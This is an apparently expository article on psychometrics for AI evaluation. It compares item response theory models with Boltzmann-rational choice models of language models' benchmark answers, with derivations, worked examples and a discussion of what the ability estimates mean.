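# Item response theory and single-rationality-parameter models of language model benchmark responses

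## Two models of a language model's wrong answers

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of whoever answers and on properties of the question. Psychologists and statisticians developed it for educational tests. Researchers now also fit these models to language models' answers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Boltzmann-rational models, which come from the study of choice in psychology and economics, account for mistakes differently. They assume that a chooser favours better options, and a single number, the rationality parameter, controls how reliably it does so. Both approaches use right and wrong answers to estimate a number for each language model, but the two numbers have different meanings.

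The data form a response table, with one row per language model and one column per item (a benchmark question or task). In the invented example below, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Language model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

There are two possible explanations for the six errors. Items 4 and 5 may be hard, since two of the three language models missed each of them. Alternatively, A may be dependable and C erratic, with luck determining which items each one missed. C answered item 5 correctly where both stronger language models failed, which is difficult to square with the first explanation unless C guessed. Fifteen answers are too few to decide between the two. Real tables are much larger. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*,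 Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 language models on 5,255 items.

### Item response theory

The simplest item response model gives each language model one number and each item one number. Its usual names are the one-parameter logistic model (1PL) and the Rasch model. Write $X_{ij}=1$ when language model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly. Then

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

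where $\theta_i$ is the ability of the language model, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the item, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A language model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

Under the 1PL every item's curve is equally steep. That is a strong assumption, since some items separate strong respondents from weak ones cleanly and others hardly do so at all. (A wrong answer key is one reason. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many of the items that separate language models poorly were mislabelled.) The two-parameter model (2PL) therefore adds a discrimination $a_j>0$ for each item:

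$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

A language model whose ability lies one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if the item's discrimination is 2, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5. For a model one unit below the difficulty, the chances are 12% and 38%. So a right or wrong answer to an item with low discrimination is weak evidence of whether the model's ability is above or below the item's difficulty.

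Neither formula allows for guessing, because both let the chance of success fall to zero as ability falls. The three-parameter model (3PL) puts a floor $c_j$ under the curve:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=c_j+(1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fits all three versions to language models and describes the floor as the chance that a minimally capable model answers correctly. With a floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, a language model one unit below the difficulty succeeds 45% of the time instead of 27%. A model at the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, so $b$ marks a 50% success rate only when there is no guessing parameter. The floor matters most for multiple-choice items, since a blind guess almost never succeeds on open-ended arithmetic.

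These formulas come from mid-century work on school and aptitude tests. The American psychometrician Frederic Lord set out the approach in his doctoral thesis, published as a monograph in 1952. Allan Birnbaum worked out the logistic versions later that decade, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his own models in 1960. Rasch's followers still disagree with the rest of the field about what the 1PL is for. They regard equal discrimination as a condition that a proper measuring instrument must meet, so when an item does not fit the model, they suspect the item. Most other users of IRT add parameters until the model fits the answers. People who apply IRT to language models have mostly taken the second approach, which makes sense when they did not design the benchmark.

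"Ability" is a technical term here, and its meaning depends on the scoring rule. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues counted a safe response as a correct answer, so on a benchmark of harmful requests, a language model that refused everything would get the highest possible $\theta$, regardless of its other capabilities.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

The Boltzmann-rational model starts from a set of options and a utility for each of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used it to describe people whose behaviour gives a robot evidence about what they want. The probability that the chooser picks option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is

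$$P(c)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,u(c)\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\,u(c')\big)}$$

where $u(c)$ is the utility of the option and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. Suppose a question has four options, the correct one is worth 1 and each wrong one is worth 0. With $\beta=0$ the choice is random and the chance of success is 25%. It rises to 48% at $\beta=1$ and 87% at $\beta=3$, and it approaches certainty as $\beta$ grows without limit. The utilities matter as much as $\beta$ does. If the correct option is worth only 0.5 more than the others, a chooser with $\beta=3$ gets it right 60% of the time. This difference in worth between the correct option and a wrong one is the utility gap, $\Delta$.

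Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If an agent chooses as randomly as possible while keeping its average reward within a set distance of the best reward, its choices follow the formula above. The larger that distance, the lower the agent's $\beta$.

The formula is much older than its use in AI, and it has two rival interpretations. L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959 treated a person's choices as random in themselves. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each choice as determinate and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know, according to the scientific background to the 2000 economics Nobel Prize, which he shared. In his account, an option's utility is the sum of a part the analyst can model and a part the analyst cannot see, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the unseen parts are independent and follow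 a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities take exactly the exponential form. The parameter in the place of $\beta$ is then inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unseen part, which is why $1/\beta$ is called the "noise scale".

Luce started from the axiom that the odds between two options should not change when other options join or leave the set. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that the exponential form follows if those odds depend only on the difference in value and better options are always more likely to be chosen. The proof needs at least three options. With two, any increasing curve satisfies the axiom, so Luce's argument gives no special reason to prefer the logistic curve for answers scored as right or wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that Boltzmann rationality is not the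 only plausible model of noisy choice.

AI researchers took up the formula in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. Early methods assumed that people act optimally. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that the field soon moved to noisy choice, but that most researchers either left $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. They argue for estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind, because demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let $\beta$ vary from one judgment to the next, lowering it where an AI judge rates a cognitive bias as likely. Researchers who use the model for its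 original purpose therefore already worry that one noise scale is too few.

In reward learning, the utilities are unknown and $\beta$ is mostly a nuisance, whereas on a benchmark $\beta$ is the quantity of interest and the answer key already identifies the best option. But the key does not show how much better that option is. Pitis points out that choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the utilities, so doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability the same. For the same reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats a known calibration reward as a requirement for estimating $\beta$ at all. Estimating $\beta$ for a language model therefore requires assuming a utility gap or taking one from outside the response table.

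The model also needs a list of options. A multiple-choice question supplies one, but an open-ended maths problem does not, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an analyst who has to imagine the options may get them wrong. Pitis gives an example with 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability together, because there are more of them. An item response model needs only the score, so it avoids this problem.

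### Why β is not the sampling temperature

The terminology can be confusing. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), for instance, calls $\beta$ a "temperature parameter", although $\beta$ multiplies the utilities and a temperature would normally divide them. A language model's own temperature is a different parameter from $\beta$.

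A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z$ for every possible next token, and the software draws one with probability proportional to $\exp(z/T)$. The user or developer sets the sampling temperature $T$. In this formula $1/T$ has the same position as $\beta$ in a Boltzmann-rational model of a benchmark, but it multiplies scores that rank next tokens by what the language model learned in training, while $\beta$ multiplies utilities that rank whole answers by the answer key.

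As $T$ approaches zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so a language model whose highest-scoring tokens spell out a wrong answer gives that answer every time, whereas wrong answers disappear as $\beta$ approaches infinity. If a language model answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly at temperature zero, and the utility gap is 1 on every question, its $\beta$ is about 1.5, even though sampling adds no randomness to its output. This $\beta$ may only reflect a mixture of questions the model always gets right and questions it always gets wrong. McFadden's interpretation fits this case better than Luce's, because the "noise" is the analyst's ignorance of which questions belong to which group.

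Temperature zero does not make answers fully repeatable either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per item at that setting. When they later queried 16 of the services again, on 500 items each, they had to account for services whose answers had changed. A table with one answer per service and item cannot show how much of the error would recur on a second attempt.

### Three meanings of "one noise scale"

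The phrase can refer to at least three assumptions, and evidence against one of them may leave another standing.

The strictest version assumes that each language model has one $\beta$ and that every item has the same utility gap. If the items also have the same number of options, each language model has the same chance of success on all of them. In the invented table, the best estimates would be 80% on every item for A, 60% for B and 40% for C, and only chance would explain why all three solved item 1 and only one solved item 5. This is implausible for real benchmarks, where some items are solved by nearly every language model and others by almost none, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note. A looser version keeps the single $\beta$ but lets the gaps differ, provided that they come from outside the table, for example from the payoffs of a game. Both versions count as single-noise-scale models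 because neither has parameters fitted to individual items.

The 1PL has one noise scale in a weaker sense. All items share one slope, meaning the steepness of the success curve, but each item has its own difficulty, so the 1PL can fit hard items. It does not allow discrimination, which the slope measures, to differ between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that statistical tests reject equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks. This is evidence against the 1PL, but not against a single $\beta$ combined with unequal, known utility gaps, because in that model the chance of success already responds more sharply to $\beta$ on some items than on others.

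The last assumption, which concerns the rows of the table, is that all language models share a slope. The standard 1PL, 2PL and 3PL all make this assumption. Discrimination in them belongs to the item, and no parameter allows one language model to be more erratic than another. Yet two language models could both solve half of the items at difficulty 0 and differ at every other difficulty. A language model with a slope of 2.2 would solve 90% of items one unit easier and 10% of items one unit harder, while one with a slope of 0.5 would solve 62% and 38%. The 1PL, 2PL and 3PL would have to give both the same $\theta$. A separate slope for each language model would capture the difference, and it is arguably closer than $\theta$ to what people mean by reliability.

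Two questions follow. First, what can a reader conclude from a reported $\theta$ or $\beta$ about new items or a different kind of task? Second, when do errors depend on the task in a way that takes item parameters to describe, and when would one $\beta$ with independently measured gaps describe them equally well? Published evidence on the second question is limited because almost all comparisons are between item response models. Researchers have rarely fitted a model with one noise scale and no item parameters to benchmark data, so much of the case for or against such a model has to rest on inference.

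## How the two models are related mathematically

When every item has the same utility gap and the same number of options, ranking language models by $\beta$ gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. If the gap differs between items, the formula becomes a restricted version of the 2PL, in which one number per item determines both difficulty and discrimination.

### When every item has the same utility gap

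Take an item with one correct option and $K$ wrong ones, where the correct option is worth $\Delta$ more than each of the others. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so let each wrong option be worth 0 and the correct one $\Delta$. The general formula then gives

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{\exp(\beta\Delta)}{\exp(\beta\Delta)+K}$$

With one $\Delta$ for the whole benchmark, only $K$ can make one item harder than another. A language model with $\beta\Delta=\ln 9\approx 2.20$ would answer 90% of two-option items correctly, 75% of four-option items and 50% of ten-option items. It would have the same 75% chance of correctly answering a four-option item about the capital of France as one about a result in algebraic topology.

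When all items have the same number of options, the best-fitting value of $\beta\Delta$ is the one that reproduces the language model's overall accuracy $\bar p$:

$$\beta\Delta=\ln K+\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

The right-hand side increases with $\bar p$, so in this version $\beta$ is accuracy on a different scale, and ranking language models by either one gives the same order.

An invented example shows how much accuracy is lost by ignoring differences between items. Suppose a language model's true success rates on five four-option items are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40. The average is 0.75, so with plenty of data the single-parameter fit gives $\beta\Delta=\ln 9$ and predicts 0.75 for every item. That is 20 percentage points too low for the first three items, and 25 and 35 points too high for the other two. Log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, is minus the natural logarithm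 of the probability assigned to the result that occurred. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. The expected log loss per answer is 0.56 nats with the single rate and 0.39 with the item-specific rates. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 57% and 68% for the actual results.

The figure of 0.39 depends on knowing the true rates. An analyst has to estimate five rates instead of one, and with few answers per item, the estimation errors could cancel the advantage.

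Shared errors are another sign that items differ in difficulty. If two language models both have these five success rates, and their errors on any given item are independent, they would both miss the same item 12% of the time, twice the 6% expected if every item had a success rate of 0.75. A response table can therefore reveal unequal difficulty even with one answer per cell, though a single row is not enough because it holds only one result for each item.

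### Unequal gaps and Ramsay's quotient model

Now let each item have its own gap $\Delta_j$ and each language model its own $\beta_i$, and keep $K$ the same throughout. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$ turns it into a logistic curve:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\beta_i\Delta_j-\ln K)=\sigma\!\left(\Delta_j\Big(\beta_i-\frac{\ln K}{\Delta_j}\Big)\right)$$

This is the 2PL with $\beta_i$ as the ability, $a_j=\Delta_j$ as the discrimination and $b_j=(\ln K)/\Delta_j$ as the difficulty.

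Psychometricians have had the same curve since 1989, when James Ramsay proposed it as an alternative to the Rasch model. Ramsay divided a positive ability $\xi$ by a positive item difficulty $B$ instead of subtracting one from the other:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{\exp(\xi/B)}{K+\exp(\xi/B)}$$

Robitzsch (2023), in *Relating the Ramsay Quotient Model to the Classical D-Scoring Rule*, rewrites this quotient model as a 2PL with $a=1/B$ and $b=B\ln K$. If $K$ is the same for all items, then so is the product $a\times b=\ln K$. Setting $\xi=\beta$ and $B=1/\Delta$ makes Ramsay's formula identical to the Boltzmann choice formula. Ramsay's model has no utilities, so the psychometric literature offers no independent reason to interpret $1/B$ as the value of a right answer.

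For four-option items ($K=3$), two different gaps give these values:

| Utility gap $\Delta$ | Discrimination $a$ | Difficulty $b$ | Success at $\beta=1$ | Success at $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The item with the small gap is harder for both language models and also separates them less. Doubling $\beta$ adds 12 percentage points on this item and 24 on the other. The single-noise-scale model allows no exception to this pattern. A four-option item of difficulty 3 must have a discrimination of 0.37, so success rises only from 41% one unit below the difficulty to 59% one unit above it. An unrestricted 2PL could give the same item a discrimination of 3, so that success rises from 5% to 95% over the same range. A maths problem that depends on knowing one advanced theorem might behave like that, but a single-noise-scale model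 with known gaps cannot describe such an item.

Multiplying a published $a$ by a published $b$ does not test this restriction, because IRT software usually sets the zero of the ability scale at the average respondent, whereas the zero of $\beta$ is random choice. A geometric form of the restriction avoids this problem. At $\beta=0$, every item with $K$ wrong options has a success rate of $1/(K+1)$, so the curves for these items must all pass through one point and fan out from it.

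Robitzsch's estimates for a verbal comprehension test taken by 4,441 students allow a rough check of the quotient model against human data. The model requires harder items to have lower discriminations. In the ordinary 2PL, the four items that fewer than half of the students solved have an average discrimination of 0.80, against 1.52 for the other ten. But the exact relation does not hold. If all the curves met at one point, items with nearly equal discriminations would have nearly equal difficulties, yet two items with discriminations of 1.85 and 1.98 have difficulties of −2.02 and −0.42.

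Hard items can also have steeper response curves than easy ones in a model of the same family. Robitzsch wanted a model in which hard items count for more, and got one by applying Ramsay's formula to wrong answers instead of right ones. The link between difficulty and flatter curves therefore comes from the substantive assumption that ability multiplies the advantage of the right answer.

### When K is a free parameter

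Ramsay's version also lets $K$ differ between items, which gives each item two parameters again. The only remaining restriction is that ability must be positive. *A Note on Equivalent and Nonequivalent Parametrizations* (2024) fits this version to human test data. The ten items it lists from a matrix-reasoning test have eight options each, so a Boltzmann-rational model would set $K=7$, which gives a 12.5% success rate under random choice. The estimated discriminations and difficulties instead imply values of $K$ from about 1.2 to about 118, and random-choice success rates from 45% down to less than 1%. These estimates describe the shapes of the curves and no longer reflect the number of wrong options.

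Evidence that the looser version fits well is therefore weak support for the stricter one. Ramsay compared the quotient model with the Rasch model, and with a Rasch model corrected for guessing, on statistical properties and fit to actual test data. Ramsay wanted to give test analysts a wider choice of minimal models, which are useful for small and medium-sized samples. The 2024 comparison covers six public datasets and four assumed ability distributions: normal, skewed, positive-only, and bounded to an interval. The normal distribution did not fit best on any dataset. On three datasets, all the alternatives fit substantially better, and the bounded distribution was clearly best on two of those.

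A better fit for positive-valued ability does not show that ability has a true zero, because it may mean only that a few respondents were far ahead of the rest. *A Note on Equivalent and Nonequivalent Parametrizations* also reports a simulation in which ability was skewed but unbounded, and the skewed model was not among the candidates. The model with positive-valued ability then most often scored best on the usual model-selection criterion. None of these comparisons tested whether $a\times b$ is the same for every item, the restriction that distinguishes a model with one gap per item from the ordinary 2PL.

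For open-ended tasks, it is unclear what $K$ should be, and the choice affects how steep the curves are. To go from a 50% to a 90% chance of success, a language model's $\beta$ must increase by a factor of $1+(\ln 9)/(\ln K)$. This factor is 3 with three wrong options, about 1.16 with a million equally bad wrong answers, and about 1.11 with a billion. As $K$ grows, success on each task becomes nearly impossible below some threshold of $\beta$ and nearly certain above it. Since nobody can count the wrong answers to a proof or a programming task, $K$ would have to be estimated as another parameter, though perhaps one shared by the whole benchmark.

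### The guessing floor and accuracy below chance

On multiple-choice items, the Boltzmann form has the advantage of setting the floor at $1/(K+1)$ without an extra parameter like the 3PL's $c_j$. The curves also differ slightly in shape, because the Boltzmann curve reaches its floor at $\beta=0$, while the 3PL curve only approaches its floor as ability falls without limit.

If $\beta$ and the gap $\Delta$ are both zero or more, the probability of success cannot fall below $1/(K+1)$. A language model that gets 10% of a set of four-option items right over many attempts has $\beta\Delta=\ln(0.3/0.9)\approx-1.10$, so either $\beta$ or $\Delta$ must be negative.

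A negative $\beta$ would make the language model favor worse answers on every item, so it would also fail easy items that it in fact answers correctly. The only remaining possibility is a negative gap on those particular items, in which case a higher $\beta$ lowers the success rate. With a gap of −1, the success rate falls from 25% at $\beta=0$ to 11% at $\beta=1$ and 4% at $\beta=2$. Trick questions could behave this way, since a language model that follows a popular misconception more consistently will be wrong more often.

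However, this changes what "utility" means. Pitis proves that a Boltzmann-rational agent's expected reward never falls as $\beta$ rises. If the answer key defines the reward, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, expected reward equals accuracy, so accuracy cannot fall either. If accuracy falls on an item as $\beta$ rises, the language model's choices must therefore follow some other ranking of the options. The analyst can call that ranking the language model's utility, but can no longer infer it from the answer key and has no guarantee that it is the same for two language models.

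Item response models handle below-chance accuracy more easily than single-rationality-parameter models do. Under the 1PL and 2PL, a weak language model can have a 10% chance of answering a four-option item correctly, and the 3PL can fit a floor below chance. But none of the three allows success to fall as ability rises, because they assume discrimination is positive. When an item shows that pattern, analysts normally suspect its answer key first.

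A related complication arises when wrong options differ in plausibility. If $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the correct option and wrong option $k$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(-\beta\Delta_k)}$$

Suppose one wrong option is only 0.1 worse than the right one and two others are 5 worse. The success rate rises quickly from 25% at $\beta=0$ to 52% at $\beta=1$, because the language model almost stops choosing the two poor options. It then rises slowly to 73% at $\beta=10$, because the language model still often chooses the close competitor. No 2PL curve has this shape, since a 2PL curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. Here the slope on that scale falls from the average gap, 3.37, towards the smallest one, 0.1. The equivalence with the quotient model therefore depends on all the wrong options of an item being equally bad.

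### Ratios and differences

The Rasch model depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, $\theta-b$, while the quotient model depends on their ratio, $\beta/(1/\Delta)=\beta\Delta$. This affects which comparisons between language models hold across items.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI evaluation, explains that in the Rasch model, dividing one language model's odds of success on an item by another's cancels the item's difficulty. The result is $\exp(\theta_i-\theta_k)$ on every item. Differences in ability are therefore meaningful, but the zero point is a convention, so it makes no sense to call one language model twice as able as another.

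In the quotient model the same calculation gives $\exp\big((\beta_i-\beta_k)\Delta_j\big)$, which still depends on the item. A different quantity is free of it. Take the log-odds of success and add $\ln K$, so that random choice scores zero. The result is $\beta_i\Delta_j$, and dividing one language model's value by another's leaves $\beta_i/\beta_k$ whatever the gap is. A language model with twice the $\beta$ is twice as far above chance on every item, on this scale. (This follows from the formula by plain algebra.)

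A change of notation can turn a model based on the difference between ability and difficulty into one based on their ratio, so this choice does not really separate the two models. With $A=e^{\theta}$ and $D=e^{b}$, the Rasch model becomes $P=A/(A+D)$, which depends only on the ratio $A/D$. *A Note on Equivalent and Nonequivalent Parametrizations* makes the same point about the 2PL, where no data can distinguish the version with unbounded ability from the version that uses the exponential of that ability. Data can distinguish models by the curve that relates the ratio to the probability of success.

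| Ability divided by difficulty | Rasch model | Quotient model, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Difficulty here means $D$ in the Rasch model and $1/\Delta$ in the quotient model. At zero ability, the Rasch model predicts certain failure, while the quotient model predicts blind guessing. When the log-odds of success are plotted against log ability, the quotient model's curve is steeper than the Rasch model's once ability exceeds difficulty.

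This also qualifies a conclusion about the 2PL in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter. If the probability of success is a single increasing function of the sum of a number for the language model and a number for the item, all items share a common unit of ability. Unequal discriminations normally break that property, since each item converts ability into log-odds at its own rate, and the chapter treats a need for item-specific slopes as evidence against it. The quotient model with a common $K$ is an exception. Its slopes are unequal, but success still depends on a sum because $\ln(\beta\Delta)=\ln\beta+\ln\Delta$. A test of this property could reject the Rasch and quotient models together, but it could not distinguish between them.

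There is also a psychological argument for giving ability a natural zero, from *Cognitive psychology meets psychometric theory* (van der Maas, Molenaar and colleagues, 2011). It starts from the diffusion model of two-choice decisions, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person gives the matching answer. The drift is the average direction and speed of the evidence. If the process starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has unit variance, the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(s\,v)$, where $s$ is the distance between the boundaries and $v$ is the drift towards the correct one.

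Francis Tuerlinckx and Paul De Boeck proved in 2005 that such a diffusion model leads to the 2PL. The drift is then the person's trait minus the item's position, and the distance between the boundaries becomes the discrimination. This makes sense for attitudes, because someone who opposes a policy drifts towards "against", and thinking longer makes that answer more certain. On an ability test, it implies that a person whose ability is below the item's difficulty drifts towards the wrong answer, and that extra care makes the error more likely. Someone who has no idea should guess instead. Van der Maas and colleagues concluded that, if a diffusion process produces the answers, standard IRT models suit attitudes but not ability tests.

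In their alternative, drift is ability divided by difficulty, so it cannot be negative and the weakest person performs at chance. For a fixed distance between the boundaries, the accuracy curve is that of the quotient model with $K=1$. Robitzsch also notes the connection between Ramsay's model and diffusion models. The argument is about how people decide, so applying it to language models would require separate support for its premise. Like every model with a chance floor, the model also cannot account for below-chance accuracy, which misleading questions can produce in people as well as in language models.

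### What choices can identify

Choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the utility scale, so fitting the quotient model to a response table gives only ratios, such as one language model's $\beta$ being 1.5 times another's or one item's gap being half another's. The absolute sizes depend on a convention, such as setting the average gap to 1. If analysts fit two benchmarks separately with this convention, they cannot compare a $\beta$ of 2 on one with a $\beta$ of 3 on the other unless some items or language models appear in both tables. Games with set payoffs can fix the scale, which gives $\beta$ a unit, such as "per dollar".

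In the ordinary 2PL, an analyst can stretch the ability scale or shift all abilities and difficulties by the same amount without changing any probability. The quotient model with a known $K$ allows the stretch but not the shift, because chance performance fixes the zero of the scale.

The scale problem is part of a larger problem, which is that the Boltzmann form can fit any pattern of success rates unless the utilities are restricted. If the gap may depend on both the language model and the item, then setting $\beta_i\Delta_{ij}=\ln\big(K p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$ reproduces any table of success rates $p_{ij}$ strictly between 0 and 1. Even the Rasch model is Boltzmann-rational in this sense. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Pitis counts as an instance of Boltzmann choice. The Rasch formula therefore describes a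 Boltzmann choice between a right answer worth $\theta_i$ and a wrong answer worth $b_j$, with $\beta=1$ for every language model.

Both kinds of model can use the same formula, but they represent a language model's ability in different parts of it. In the Rasch model, a stronger language model has a larger gap between right and wrong answers, and all language models share one noise scale. In a single-noise-scale model, the gap is the same for every language model, and stronger language models respond to it more reliably.

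### What the axioms for the Boltzmann form require

To prove that the axioms allow only an exponential function, Pitis writes the odds between two options as a function of their difference in utility, $P(a)/P(b)=\psi(u_a-u_b)$. With a third option $c$, the odds of $a$ against $b$ multiplied by the odds of $b$ against $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ against $c$, so $\psi(x)\,\psi(y)=\psi(x+y)$ for any two differences $x$ and $y$. Since better options are more likely, $\psi$ must also be increasing. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so $\psi(x)=e^{\beta x}$ for some positive $\beta$, whose value the axioms do not determine.

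The axioms support the logistic curve in $\beta\Delta$ only for items with three or more options. The Rasch model's logistic curve has a separate justification. Stanford AIMS Lab proves that the logistic model is the only one based on $\theta-b$ in which the number of right answers contains all the information about ability.

Making the odds depend only on the difference in utility is a strong assumption, because it implies Luce's axiom that adding or removing other options doesn't change the odds between two options. Pitis shows how Thompson sampling violates this axiom. An agent using Thompson sampling is unsure what the options are worth, so it draws a possible value for each and picks the option with the highest draw. If option $a$ is worth 2 or 5 and option $b$ is worth 0 or 4, each with even chances, $a$ wins in three of the four equally likely cases, and the odds of $a$ over $b$ are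 3 to 1. If a third option is certainly worth 3, $a$ wins in two cases and $b$ in one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. A language model that is unsure which answer is right might well choose in a similar way.

Pitis suggests keeping two options fixed, adding or removing others, and checking whether the odds between the two change. On a multiple-choice benchmark, this would mean deleting a wrong option and asking again. Similar options, like the ten paraphrases in Pitis's example, are the most likely reason for the odds to change. If two of the three wrong options on an item are paraphrases of each other, the Boltzmann formula still gives random guessing an accuracy of 25%, but a language model that guessed among the three distinct ideas would be right a third of the time. Pitis's remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and models the choice of a group before the choice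 within it. To use it on a benchmark, someone would have to decide which wrong answers belong together, and those judgments would be information about individual items.

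## What the ability estimates mean and how precise they are

If two language models answer the same items and get the same number right, the 1PL gives them the same ability. The 2PL may give them different abilities, and a Boltzmann-rational model with known utilities may give them different values of $\beta$. The estimates differ in meaning because each statistical model summarizes a language model's answers differently.

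### What each model takes from a row of answers

A summary is "sufficient" for a parameter if the rest of the data adds no information about that parameter. To find the summary for the 1PL, treat the difficulties as known and the answers as independent given $\theta$. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole row, is then

$$\ell(\theta)=\theta\sum_j X_j-\sum_j b_jX_j-\sum_j\ln\big(1+e^{\theta-b_j}\big)$$

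Only the first term contains both the answers and $\theta$, and it depends on the answers only through the number correct. The second term depends on which items the language model solved but not on $\theta$, so it does not affect the ability estimate.

In the 2PL the first term becomes $\theta\sum_j a_jX_j$. Each right answer now counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. For a Boltzmann-rational model, let $u_j$ be the utility of the option chosen on item $j$. The log-likelihood is

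$$\ell(\beta)=\beta\sum_j u_j-\sum_j\ln\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_j}e^{\beta u(c)}$$

and the summary is the total utility earned. In all three cases, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed answers most probable) is the one at which the expected summary equals the observed one. A language model with 60 right answers out of 100 gets the $\theta$ at which the 1PL expects 60.

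Suppose three items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. One language model solves only the first two items, and another solves only the last two. The 1PL gives both a $\theta$ of 0.69. The 2PL gives the first language model 1.35 and the second −0.19, because it weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, and the weighted sums are 3 and 1.5.

Neither summary includes item difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues write that a right answer to an easy item affects the ability estimate differently from a right answer to a hard one. This matters when language models answer different items, but on a fixed set of items with equal discriminations, exchanging a right answer on an easy item for one on a hard item leaves $\theta$ unchanged. Under the 3PL, the exchange can change $\theta$, because a right answer on a hard item raises a weak language model's estimate only slightly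 when the answer may have been a guess.

The Boltzmann-rational model gives hard items less weight than easy ones, because a right answer adds the utility gap $\Delta_j$ to the total utility and the hardest items have the smallest gaps. This weighting makes sense when choosing the worse of two nearly equal options does little harm, but it is odd for a maths benchmark where the hardest problems are the main interest. If the wrong options differ in utility, the total also gives partial credit for near misses, which a table of right and wrong answers does not record.

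A language model that solves every item has no finite maximum-likelihood $\theta$ or $\beta$, because a higher value always makes its answers more probable. Hofmann and colleagues use a prior distribution for ability. This keeps the estimate finite but pulls it towards the average, and the pull can be strong when there are few items.

### Fisher information and standard errors

Fisher information measures how sharply the data can single out one value of a parameter. It adds up over independent items, and the standard error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. In the 2PL, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$ is $\sum_j a_j(X_j-P_j)$, where $P_j$ is the predicted chance of success. The variance of this derivative is the information:

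$$I(\theta)=\sum_j a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)$$

For $\beta$, each item contributes the chosen option's utility minus its expected value to the derivative. The information is therefore the variance of utility under the choice probabilities, and if an item's wrong options are all equally bad, this has the same form as in the 2PL:

$$I(\beta)=\sum_j\mathrm{Var}_\beta(u_j)=\sum_j\Delta_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is largest when success and failure are equally likely. Under the 1PL, an item whose difficulty equals the language model's ability provides 0.25 units of information, and an item four units easier or harder provides only 0.018. A model at that ability almost always solves the easier item and fails the harder one, so its answers barely depend on small differences in ability. To reduce the standard error of $\theta$ to 0.1, an evaluator needs 400 items at the model's ability or about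 5,700 items four units away. Information increases with the square of discrimination, so when difficulty matches ability, one item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5.

Very hard items are uninformative about $\beta$ for another reason. For a language model with $\beta=1$ answering four-option items, an item with a gap of 0.5 provides 0.06 units of information, one with a gap of 3 provides 1.02, and one with a gap of 8 provides 0.06. At the largest gap, the model is right 99.9% of the time. At the smallest gap, it is right 35% of the time, so the result is quite uncertain, but it would be nearly as uncertain at any other moderate value of $\beta$.

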